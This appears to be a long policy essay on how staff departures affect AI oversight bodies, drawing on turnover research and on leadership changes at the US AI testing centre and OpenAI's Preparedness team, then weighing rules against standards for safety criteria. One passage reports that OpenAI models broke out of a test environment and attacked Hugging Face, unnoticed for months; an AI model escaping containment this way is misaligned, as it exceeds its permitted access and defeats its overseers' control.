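TVA developed its method in 2002 because it expected a wave of retirements. About 35% of its nuclear workforce retired within six years, and another 35% would be eligible within the following five, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006). The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, recommended a version of the method to plants worldwide in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017). The South African power company Eskom still lists the same two factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

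Managers give each employee two ratings from 1 to 5. The attrition factor is 5 for someone likely to leave this year or next, and falls to 1 for someone likely to stay until at least the sixth year. The position factor measures how hard the person would be to replace. It is 5 for critical, undocumented knowledge that takes three to five years to acquire, with no replacement ready, and 1 for common skills that new recruits already have.

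Managers multiply the two ratings. A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, 16 to 19 for a staffing plan, and 10 to 15 for some thought about how to fill the post. Below 10, managers need only recognise what the post does and decide whether to replace its holder. The invented board might look like this:

| Domain | Expected departure | Attrition factor | Position factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
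| Biological weapons | This year | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Sabotage by the model | Third year | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Mass manipulation | This year | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Cyberattacks | Fourth year | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Automated AI research | No plans to leave | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The board should start replacing its biologist immediately. The expert on automated AI research is last in line to be replaced, despite being the hardest to replace. This person may be the only one who remembers how the board interpreted its threshold in earlier cases.

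Multiplying the factors works for retirements, which managers can foresee years ahead. AI specialists often leave at a few weeks' notice, so an attrition factor of 1 may only mean that nobody has heard of any plans to leave. The IAEA allows for this by advising a knowledge-retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever the total, because such people may also move or leave for reasons other than retirement. An AI oversight body would do well to look at the position factor first.

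Position factors are judgments, and the IAEA warns that managers tend to rate high performers as having unique and critical knowledge. It advises the management team to review the ratings together. An outstanding reviewer who writes down clear reasons and has trained a colleague should get a low position factor, while a mediocre one who keeps everything private may deserve a 5.

TVA then broke each important job into pieces of knowledge and rated them for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery. Its interviewers asked departing staff what they would tell a successor if they had only one day left. TVA's method is more useful than a truck factor for deciding what to write down or teach, though it takes much more work. The truck factor is based on who wrote the code and TVA's method rates knowledge and skills, so neither measures personal authority.

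### How many experts are enough

Suppose each expert on the same invented board independently has a 30% chance of leaving during the year, and the board can't train or hire a replacement in that time. With one expert in each of five domains, every domain remains covered only if all five experts stay, and the probability of that is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

With two experts, a domain loses its cover only if both leave, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Each domain therefore has a 91% chance of keeping at least one expert, and the chance for all five is 0.91⁵, or 62%. In general, with n experts per domain:

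chance that every domain is covered = (1 − 0.3ⁿ)⁵

With three experts per domain, the board has an 87% chance of keeping at least one expert in every domain. This means tripling its specialist staff from 5 to 15, and it still leaves about a one-in-eight chance of losing all the experts in at least one domain.

The 30% is an assumption, and a body with lower turnover would do better. TVA's 35% over six years is about 7% a year. At that rate, a board with one expert in each of five domains would have a 70% chance of keeping all five for a year. Over three years without replacements, that chance would fall to about a third.

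The calculation also assumes that departures are independent, so that one expert's leaving doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption often fails in practice. Several reviewers may resign over the same release decision, follow a respected colleague to a rival, or lose their posts in the same budget cut. In the extreme case where all the experts in a domain leave together or not at all, having a second or third adds no protection, and the figure is 17% again.

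In a milder case, one year in five is bad. Each expert has a 70% chance of leaving in a bad year and a 20% chance in any other year, so the average is still 30% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%).

| Experts per domain | Every domain covered, independent departures | Every domain covered, one bad year in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | 62% | 66% |
| 3 | 87% | 79% |
| 4 | 96% | 84% |

When departures cluster in bad years, thinly staffed boards do better on average, because fewer people leave in good years and a board with one expert per domain would probably lose somebody in a bad year anyway. Well-staffed boards do worse, because even with three experts per domain, a board has only a 12% chance of keeping all five domains covered in a bad year. Bad years may also be when a company is under most pressure to release a model. Extra experts therefore protect a board best when they wouldn't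 all leave for the same reason.

### Shops, laboratories and ambulances

The harm done by staff departures depends on more than their number. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed the US stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. Stores with higher staff turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service on average. The effect was weaker where managers insisted on "process conformance", meaning that staff did their tasks in the prescribed way. A newcomer can learn a good standard procedure more easily than a predecessor's private way of doing things.

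This was a correlation, and a badly run store may both lose staff and serve customers poorly. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who leaves. Rao and Argote (2006), in *Organizational Learning and Forgetting*, had small groups repeat a production task and replaced members of some groups partway through. Turnover did less damage in groups with specialised roles and set procedures than in groups without them.

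Kathleen Carley's computer simulation in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) used a task closer to AI oversight. The simulated organisations faced a stream of similar but never identical problems, each too complex for any one member to understand fully, and members relied on their own past experience. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover affected hierarchies less. The simulation doesn't show how large the difference would be for real people, but it suggests that the structure that works best with a stable staff may not cope best with departures.

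Field evidence from skilled workers is scarcer. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* used data on ambulance companies to separate the effects of staff turnover from those of skill decay, and found that turnover had twice the effect. Paramedics make difficult judgments under uncertainty, so they are a better comparison for AI reviewers than shop staff are, although paramedics see many more cases than reviewers do. Skill decay still matters, because a deputy who trained for a review two years ago and hasn't done one since may not be much of a replacement.

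### Replacing headmasters in Brazil

Some of the best evidence on how departures affect public bodies comes from Brazilian schools. Municipalities run most primary schools in Brazil, and politicians appoint about 60% of the headmasters in municipal schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost the 2008 or 2012 mayoral election with those where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

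*Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that a year after a change of party, the share of headmasters who had been replaced was 28 percentage points higher, and the share of teachers was 11 points higher. Test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower in fourth grade and 0.05 lower in eighth. Akhtari and colleagues point out that these losses are roughly a third the size of the gains from successful reforms such as smaller classes. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results.

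Several other explanations look unlikely. Non-municipal schools in the same places showed no change in staff replacement or scores, which rules out local shocks such as a recession. Municipal spending didn't fall, and it made no difference whether the new party was to the left or right of the old one.

The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, which explained part of the fall in scores, but not all of it. Staff also reported fewer school programmes, less training and less collaboration, which looks more like a loss of working relationships and routines.

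In *Understanding school management with public data*, Leaver, Lemos and Scur repeated the comparison for schools that kept their headmaster and found no sign of a fall in test scores or management quality. This suggests that the change of headmaster caused the falls at the other schools. But the new governments chose whom to keep, so these schools may have differed from the others in ways that also protected their scores.

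A change of leadership can do harm before the new leaders arrive. Toral found in *Turnover* that when Brazilian mayors lost close elections, their governments dismissed temporary staff and health services declined before the winner took office. An AI oversight body whose staff depend on the favour of one minister or chief executive could similarly lose reviewers several levels down when that person is replaced.

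### How much depends on the individual

Even when an organisation can fill a post at once, the new person may do the job better or worse than the last. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, measured this with 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. All the purchasing officers followed the same central rules and had to get the lowest price. On average, each officer worked with 5.2 organisations and each organisation with 4.8 officers, so the researchers could see how prices changed when an organisation switched officers. Prices fell sharply after a switch to a more effective officer and rose after a switch to a less effective one.

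Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the standard deviation in prices for the same goods. Separately, officers explained 21% and organisations 26%. Squaring these figures gives shares of the variance, which is the measure that adds up in a noise audit. Together they explained about 15% of the variance, with 4% from officers and 7% from organisations. The rest of the 15% arose because effective officers tended to work with effective organisations.

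Even a few per cent of the variance can be worth a lot of money. Best and colleagues estimate that bringing the weakest quarter of officers up to the 75th percentile would save 4.6% of procurement spending, and that doing this for both officers and organisations would save 13.9%. Individual officers matter, but at least as much of the performance comes from the organisation and remains when an officer leaves.

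The effect of a new rule also depended on who applied it. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign goods in competition with Russian ones. Prices fell by 12% among the least effective quarter of buyers, largely because more local firms entered auctions that had previously attracted few bidders. Prices fell by only 0.7% among the most effective quarter, and some of the best buyers paid more. A rule that helps a weak successor could therefore have hindered the expert who left.

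### Empty posts

At any given time, at least 30% of the leadership jobs in US Cabinet departments lack a Senate-confirmed appointee, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). In *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023), Piper and Lewis compared agencies using a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agency's performance. Agencies with vacancies of three to four years scored about one standard deviation below those with steady confirmed leadership. Piper and Lewis think the most likely reasons are that temporary leaders plan less far ahead, morale drops, and important outside partners invest less in the agency.

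Executives may rate their own agency more harshly if they resent an empty post at the top, so *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2026) used ratings from executives who work closely with the agency from outside. It again found lower performance where there were vacancies. But this doesn't show whether the vacancies or the poor performance came first. Good candidates may turn down jobs at a failing agency, and a president may leave posts empty in agencies he wants to weaken.

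Acting officials usually fill vacant posts. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a legal scholar who studies temporary leaders, concludes that acting officials generally harm performance and accountability, though some bring expertise the agency needs. An acting head may have nearly all the formal powers of a confirmed one, but colleagues know they could be gone in months. That fits the idea that authority belongs partly to the individual, although the surveys can't distinguish this explanation from poor morale or short-term planning.

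### When turnover does little harm

In an experiment at another retail chain, the chief executive asked randomly chosen store managers to try to keep staff from quitting. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* reports that the quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and fell again after a reminder, but sales didn't change. If quitting had been very costly to these stores, sales should have risen. But the managers also spent less time on customer service, which may have cancelled out a benefit from keeping experienced staff.

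Some turnover may improve performance. Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2019), in *Linking turnover to organizational performance*, studied 30 divisions of one public agency. Where tasks followed detailed standards, performance peaked at a moderate level of turnover. Newcomers can bring new knowledge, and departures can correct hiring mistakes. A new reviewer at an AI oversight body might question a lenient interpretation that colleagues have stopped noticing, or know about an attack technique they have never seen.

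Both findings come from work that an organisation can standardise, where newcomers become useful quickly. AI safety reviews are less standardised and take longer to learn, so losing an experienced reviewer probably does more harm than losing a shop assistant. The retail and procurement studies still show that individuals matter even under common rules, and that standard procedures can make departures less damaging. They don't show how much worse a frontier model's safety review would be after its lead reviewer left, because that depends on skills and a kind of task that the studies didn't measure.

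A purchasing officer also learns from seeing the price of every purchase, while an AI reviewer makes few judgments and seldom learns how they turned out. If experience makes reviewers more confident but not much more accurate, replacing one could change the body's verdicts without making them worse on average. Developers would still face a standard they had not prepared for, and the body might not notice the change unless someone had recorded how the previous reviewer made decisions.

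## What happened when people left AI oversight bodies

Two AI oversight bodies, the US government's testing centre and OpenAI's Preparedness team, have changed leaders often and publicly enough to show what departures do in practice. News stories about them tend to conflate four events: a person leaves; the procedure changes, for example because staff start reporting to somebody else; the output changes, so that the body tests or publishes more or less; or the judgments change, so that a model that would have passed under the old staff now fails, or the reverse. Any of these can happen without the others, and only a change in judgments makes a body inconsistent.

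### Two directors in three months

The Commerce Department set up the US centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release.

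In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The trade publication MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

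Control of the centre was already shifting towards the White House. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models. By the following week, Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Testing inside the government continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story.

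Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which he had led for only three weeks.

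On November 8 the centre still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where an official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

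Congress may give the most important reviews to another agency. A bill that two House members introduced on November 10 would require reviews of powerful models before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but developers would have to give the models to the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Preparedness at OpenAI

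OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to work out whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran it until July 2024, when the company moved him, without a public announcement, to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and in April 2025 he disclosed that he had left the post some weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare team at the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

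OpenAI then said that several teams shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that makes recommendations on models, had taken over all the governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired it. The group's leadership rotates every year, which a spokesperson said would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

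Rotating the chair is a reasonable way to reduce dependence on one person. A chair who knows the handover date can train a successor, and one who stays at the company can answer questions afterwards. But a year isn't long to learn a job that involves few major decisions, and rotation helps only if it happens. Agarwal had been leading the group for about two months by April 2025, so a one-year term would have ended in early 2026. The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI released that April doesn't name the group's members, so readers can't use it to check who came next. The spokesperson also described Agarwal as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary, which suggests that much still depended on one person.

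In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned that the job would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 to fill the post, which had gone about ten months without a publicly named holder.

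In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Heidecke's work had included testing for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

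Both arguments have some force. Safety staff who first see a model just before launch can do little except approve it or object, and objecting then costs the company most. If they work with the researchers from the start, they can get the training changed months earlier. But the same executive is in charge of both groups, and can settle a disagreement between them before anyone outside research hears about it.

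The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and the site added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work and differ mostly on whether these people still amount to a team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower job studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

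OpenAI had described a similar division of the work in April 2025, before it hired Scandinaro to lead that work. The company has now moved from a single head to shared responsibility twice in less than three years.

### Which changes are on record

| | US testing centre | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People left | Yes. Two directors went within about three months | Yes. Three heads of Preparedness moved to other jobs in the company, and the head of safety systems left it |
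| Procedure changed | Yes. Officials stopped public assessments, and staff reportedly answer to the White House | Yes. Safety reports to a research executive, and several leaders share preparedness work |
| Output changed | Partly. Public assessments became scarcer, but the centre still publishes some work | Unclear. Some safety reports were late or missing, but the problem began before some of the departures |
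| Judgments changed | Unknown | Unknown |

The US centre has published some research since officials called the halt, although Associated Press wrote that it had stopped. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on June 16, after the halt. NIST is also inviting comments until February 22, 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre.

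Public assessments of new American models have become hard to find, though they may have been rare even before Burns's appointment. An earlier NIST news list of the centre's work includes joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart in the Biden years, while the later model evaluations on it are of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The list may leave things out, so it is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that part of the change came with the new administration in 2025 rather than with the departures of 2026.

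Officials stopped the assessments about six weeks before Fall resigned, so the resignation can't have caused the halt. Fall may have left because the centre had lost its public role, but nobody has documented that, and the Commerce Department says the job was temporary. Burns was removed before the halt, but had been in the post for only four days, too little time to establish a way of working that could then be lost.

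Politics and national security explain the halt better. Officials outside the centre who wanted more say over testing gave the instruction, which came with an executive order. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's weapons-testing office had also taken its reports off its public website by August. A defence official said the concern was that adversaries could use AI to find American military weaknesses in them. The parallel is loose, because that office belongs to another department and had lost about 74% of its staff, but it makes a general move towards secrecy a more plausible explanation than something peculiar to Fall or Burns.

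Nobody has reported a budget cut that coincided with the halt. The centre is allocated $10 million a year, and half of a two-year government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A shortage of money limits how many models the centre can test, but it doesn't explain an order to stop publishing the results.

OpenAI's safety reporting is harder to interpret. In April 2025, a few weeks after Candela stepped down, the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. That decision filled a gap in the rules, and another Head of Preparedness might have filled it differently. But earlier that year, while Candela was still in the role, OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before the safety report on it, and that report did class the tool as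 a frontier model. Reporting had therefore slipped before Candela stepped down.

Candela's departure is also a poor explanation for a change to OpenAI's written rules that April. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new framework dropped a promise to test models after further training in certain dangerous fields. OpenAI said Candela had been closely involved in preparing that framework.

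The 2026 reorganisation has several possible causes besides the loss of particular people. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left that year, many from jobs unrelated to safety. Chen's argument for integration may also be the real reason. Earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, when both leaders left in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage resigned that October. The dates alone don't show whether a company closed a team because its leader left, or the leader left because the company had lost interest in the team.

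Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro all took other jobs at OpenAI when they left the post, so their successors could at least ask them how they had reached earlier decisions. Authority may have been harder to pass on. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, the team lost authority as well as knowledge when he was reassigned.

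### Did the judgments change?

The closest thing to a test at OpenAI came in early August 2026, just after the reported break-up. The company slowed work on its next model because it found that the model's hacking abilities had reached the critical threshold. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still restrain a release, but the company hasn't said who made the decision, so it may not have been the oversight body.

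This case doesn't show that the standard survived intact. By then, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After that, almost any reviewer might have slowed a model with extreme hacking abilities, with or without the standard.

The breakout is also a reason not to assume that the old arrangement worked well. It went on for months before anyone caught it, and for much of that time OpenAI had a Preparedness team with a single head. It is unclear whether that team was responsible for noticing it.

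Even a large change in the US centre's judgment could have no effect on what the government does. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The centre seems to have tested a model days beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over.

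### Britain's institute changes its director

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest comparison to the US centre. It also tests frontier models without the power to regulate them, and its leadership also changed. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. In summer 2026, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the institute had found, but none that the US centre had found.

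The institute therefore kept producing findings that developers used. Outsiders cannot establish the same about the US centre, but the absence of American findings is hard to interpret, because developers choose which findings to include and the White House had just restricted what the centre could publish. The institute's record is good evidence about its output but only weak evidence about its standards, because outsiders cannot tell whether it would have judged the same weaknesses equally serious under the previous director.

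The two bodies handled a change of director differently, but they also differ greatly in size. The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, according to Transformer. The Associated Press reports that its budget is about eight times as large, apparently because it leaves out the American loan. Both figures imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. A larger staff can absorb a departure more easily. When its director changed, the British institute also kept its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who has influence as the prime minister's AI adviser.

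Yet the US centre had continuity among its experts as well. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, but keeping him didn't protect its public reports. Some members of Congress want to write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, which would make it harder for an administration to sideline. These changes might do more for the centre's output than an excellent director would, though a legal mandate wouldn't make successive directors reach the same judgments.

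### What outsiders would need to see

A dated list of every model the US centre has tested, including those whose results stay secret, would show whether testing really continued after June. A log of instructions from other parts of the government would show who ordered the halt and whether the director objected. The White House finalised the current procedure, a voluntary testing framework, in August but still hadn't released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

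Outsiders would need to know who served on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and when, what the group recommended for each model, and whether the chief executive accepted each recommendation. Some staff apparently lacked this kind of information too. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former employee told Obsolete. If the chair really does rotate every year, researchers could use these records to compare chairs, as they have compared bank examiners. But the comparison would be far less precise because each chair would judge only a handful of models.

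Even a full list of verdicts wouldn't show whether the judgments had changed, because the models change too. Suppose a body's old staff required extra safeguards for 2 models out of 10, and the new staff require them for 6 of the next 10. The new staff may be stricter, or the new models may be more dangerous. To find out, the body can give the new staff the 10 old files with the verdicts removed. If they pick out the same 2 models, the standard has probably held and the models have become riskier. If they pick out 6, the standard has changed, unless they are relying on something nobody knew at the time, such as a newer method of attack. The new staff should therefore say which verdicts depend on later knowledge.

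Much of the evidence in these files is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, but a body could usually publish the number of verdicts that changed without revealing how a model might help someone make a weapon.

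## Codified criteria: how much judgment written rules can replace

New staff are more likely to reach the same verdicts as their predecessors if they have written criteria to follow. Codified criteria are written tests, thresholds or weights for deciding a case, and they vary widely in how much judgment they leave to the reviewer. A rule attaches a fixed consequence to a fact that people can establish with little dispute, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard states an aim and lets the reviewer decide what meets it, like a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. A structured test lists the factors that count and gives each a fixed weight.

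### One criterion, written three ways

Suppose an oversight body wants developers to add safeguards to any model that would give hackers a lot of help. It could write the criterion in any of these forms:

| Form | Criterion | Left to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A model that solves 60% or more of the body's hacking tasks needs extra safeguards before release | Whether the test run was valid |
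| Structured test | Score the model from 0 to 10 on hacking ability (50% of the total), weakness of existing safeguards (30%) and breadth of access (20%). A total of 6 or more means extra safeguards | The three scores |
| Standard | The developer must make a strong argument that release won't make serious cyberattacks significantly more likely | What "strong", "serious" and "significantly" mean, which evidence matters, and how to weigh it |

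A model that solves 58% of the tasks passes under the rule, whoever reviews it. But the score depends on how the staff ran the test, so removing the reviewer's judgment gives the tester more influence. A model that solved 58% of the tasks with one attempt at each might have solved 66% with five.

Under the structured test, a reviewer might score a model 5 for ability, 7 for weakness of safeguards and 6 for access. The total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.8, so the model passes. A colleague who gives safeguards an 8 gets 6.1, and it fails. Reviewers can still reach opposite verdicts, but only when the total is close to 6, because a one-point disagreement about safeguards moves it by 0.3. The test also fixes the weights. Otherwise, a reviewer who accepted the first reviewer's scores but gave safeguards 60% of the weight and the other factors 20% each would have reached 6.4. Bank examiners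 disagreed about weights in this way, and moderate limits on their discretion seemed to reduce noise without losing accuracy.

The standard gives the least protection against a change of staff, because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an argument is strong. But of the three, only the standard lets a reviewer act on something nobody listed. If the model invents a kind of attack that none of the test tasks cover, it still scores 58% and passes under the rule.

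### When a rule is worth writing

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the best-known account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished the two by when someone works out what the law requires in a given situation. With a rule, lawmakers do this before people act, and with a standard, a judge or official does it afterwards.

Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, because lawmakers have to study situations that may never arise. The rule is then easier to apply, because officials can look up the answer. The people who have to obey it can look it up too, which makes them more likely to comply. Lawmakers draft the rule only once, but it saves work in every case. Rules are therefore the better choice when many similar cases come up, and standards are better when cases are rare or unlike one another.

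Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like, despite the common complaint that rules are crude, and an official applying a standard can ignore most of the details of a case.

Suppose a rule takes 200 hours to write and saves reviewers 5 hours per case:

cases needed to break even = 200 / 5 = 40

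A body that reviews 10 models a year would need four years to recover the 200 hours spent writing a rule, and few rules about frontier AI last that long. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and revised it four times in the next 21 months, so each version lasted about five months on average. To recover 200 hours in five months, reviewers would have to apply the rule eight times a month. A revision takes less work than a new rule, but even if it took 50 hours, they would have to apply it twice a month.

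Whole releases are probably too rare and too varied to pass this test. But each review contains many smaller decisions that recur, such as whether a broken test environment invalidates a result, or whether a refusal counts as a failure to do the task. If each review involves 30 such decisions, a body will have made 300 after ten reviews. It can write rules for these small decisions early and keep a standard for the overall verdict.

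Companies could also share the work. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. If all 12 used the same rule, each would need to apply it only three or four times to reach 40 cases, but any mistake in the rule would affect all of them.

The calculation leaves out the most important factor, the harm a wrong verdict can do. Two hundred hours is five weeks of one person's work, and a body would gladly spend it to avoid releasing a dangerous model. When a body can't write a good rule, it is usually because nobody yet knows enough about the risk to say where the threshold should be.

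In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis thought officials had far more discretion than they needed, but he didn't want to abolish it. He proposed to confine it with outer limits, structure how officials use it within those limits (for example, by having them publish their policies and reasons), and check it by having someone else review the result. An oversight body could forbid its chief reviewer to approve any model above a certain score, and require written answers to a fixed set of questions about every model below it.

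Davis also thought that agencies put off writing rules because they believed a rule had to be general. He suggested that they start by deciding a few hypothetical cases. A body that can't define "highly relied on" could still declare that a company highly relies on a model if its engineers deploy the model's code without reading it. Reviewers could then treat these examples much like precedents.

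### American judges with and without binding rules

The best evidence on how much written criteria reduce disagreement comes from US federal courts, where judges have sentenced offenders under very few rules, then binding guidelines, then advisory ones.

Until the late 1980s, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. In a study published in 1974, researchers sent identical case files to 50 judges in the region that includes New York. For one defendant, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. The study was in effect a noise audit, though it probably overstated the noise. A reanalysis found that much of the spread came from judges' different assumptions about when the parole board would release the prisoner.

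Binding guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge scored the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record, then used the two scores to find one of 258 boxes in a grid. Each box gave a range of sentences, with the top at most 25% above the bottom. A judge could go below the range if the prosecutor confirmed that the defendant had helped convict others. A judge could also go above or below it by explaining on the record what made the case atypical.

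*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) measured the effect using 77,201 cases from 26 court offices that assigned cases at random. Because of the random assignment, lasting differences in sentencing within an office must come from the judges, as with the rotation of bank examiners. The expected gap between two typical judges fell from 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. The gap in months fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences were getting longer.

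Binding rules therefore seem to have removed about a third of the relative gap, but the true effect may be smaller. The gap may already have been shrinking, and Congress introduced many mandatory minimum sentences in the same years. When Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, leaving out the transition year, the gap fell by too little to rule out chance.

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two rulings in 2007 gave judges still more freedom to depart from them. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used records of almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled. In Yang's 2013 draft, which used a larger sample, a judge one standard deviation harsher than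 average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 4.9 and 3.9 months, which measure the gap between two judges.

Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding version. Working under binding rules apparently left a habit of following them, so a body that relaxes a rule may see little change until the staff who worked under it leave.

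Yang also found that prosecutors seemed to decide whether to bring charges with mandatory minimums based on which judge had the case. Limiting a judge's discretion can give more power to whoever acts earlier. In AI oversight, that could be the person who picks the tests and decides how hard to push the model.

In a 2010 survey, 75% of judges said the advisory system, which gave them more freedom, served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges had an obvious interest in keeping that freedom, but they had also seen the cases that the grid fitted badly. Neither study measured whether sentences were just, and Anderson and colleagues warned that the guidelines may have treated some very different offenders too much alike.

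### Why a checklist may change little

A checklist lists what reviewers should look at but not how they should decide. Many oversight documents are like this, with a heading for each kind of risk and a blank space underneath.

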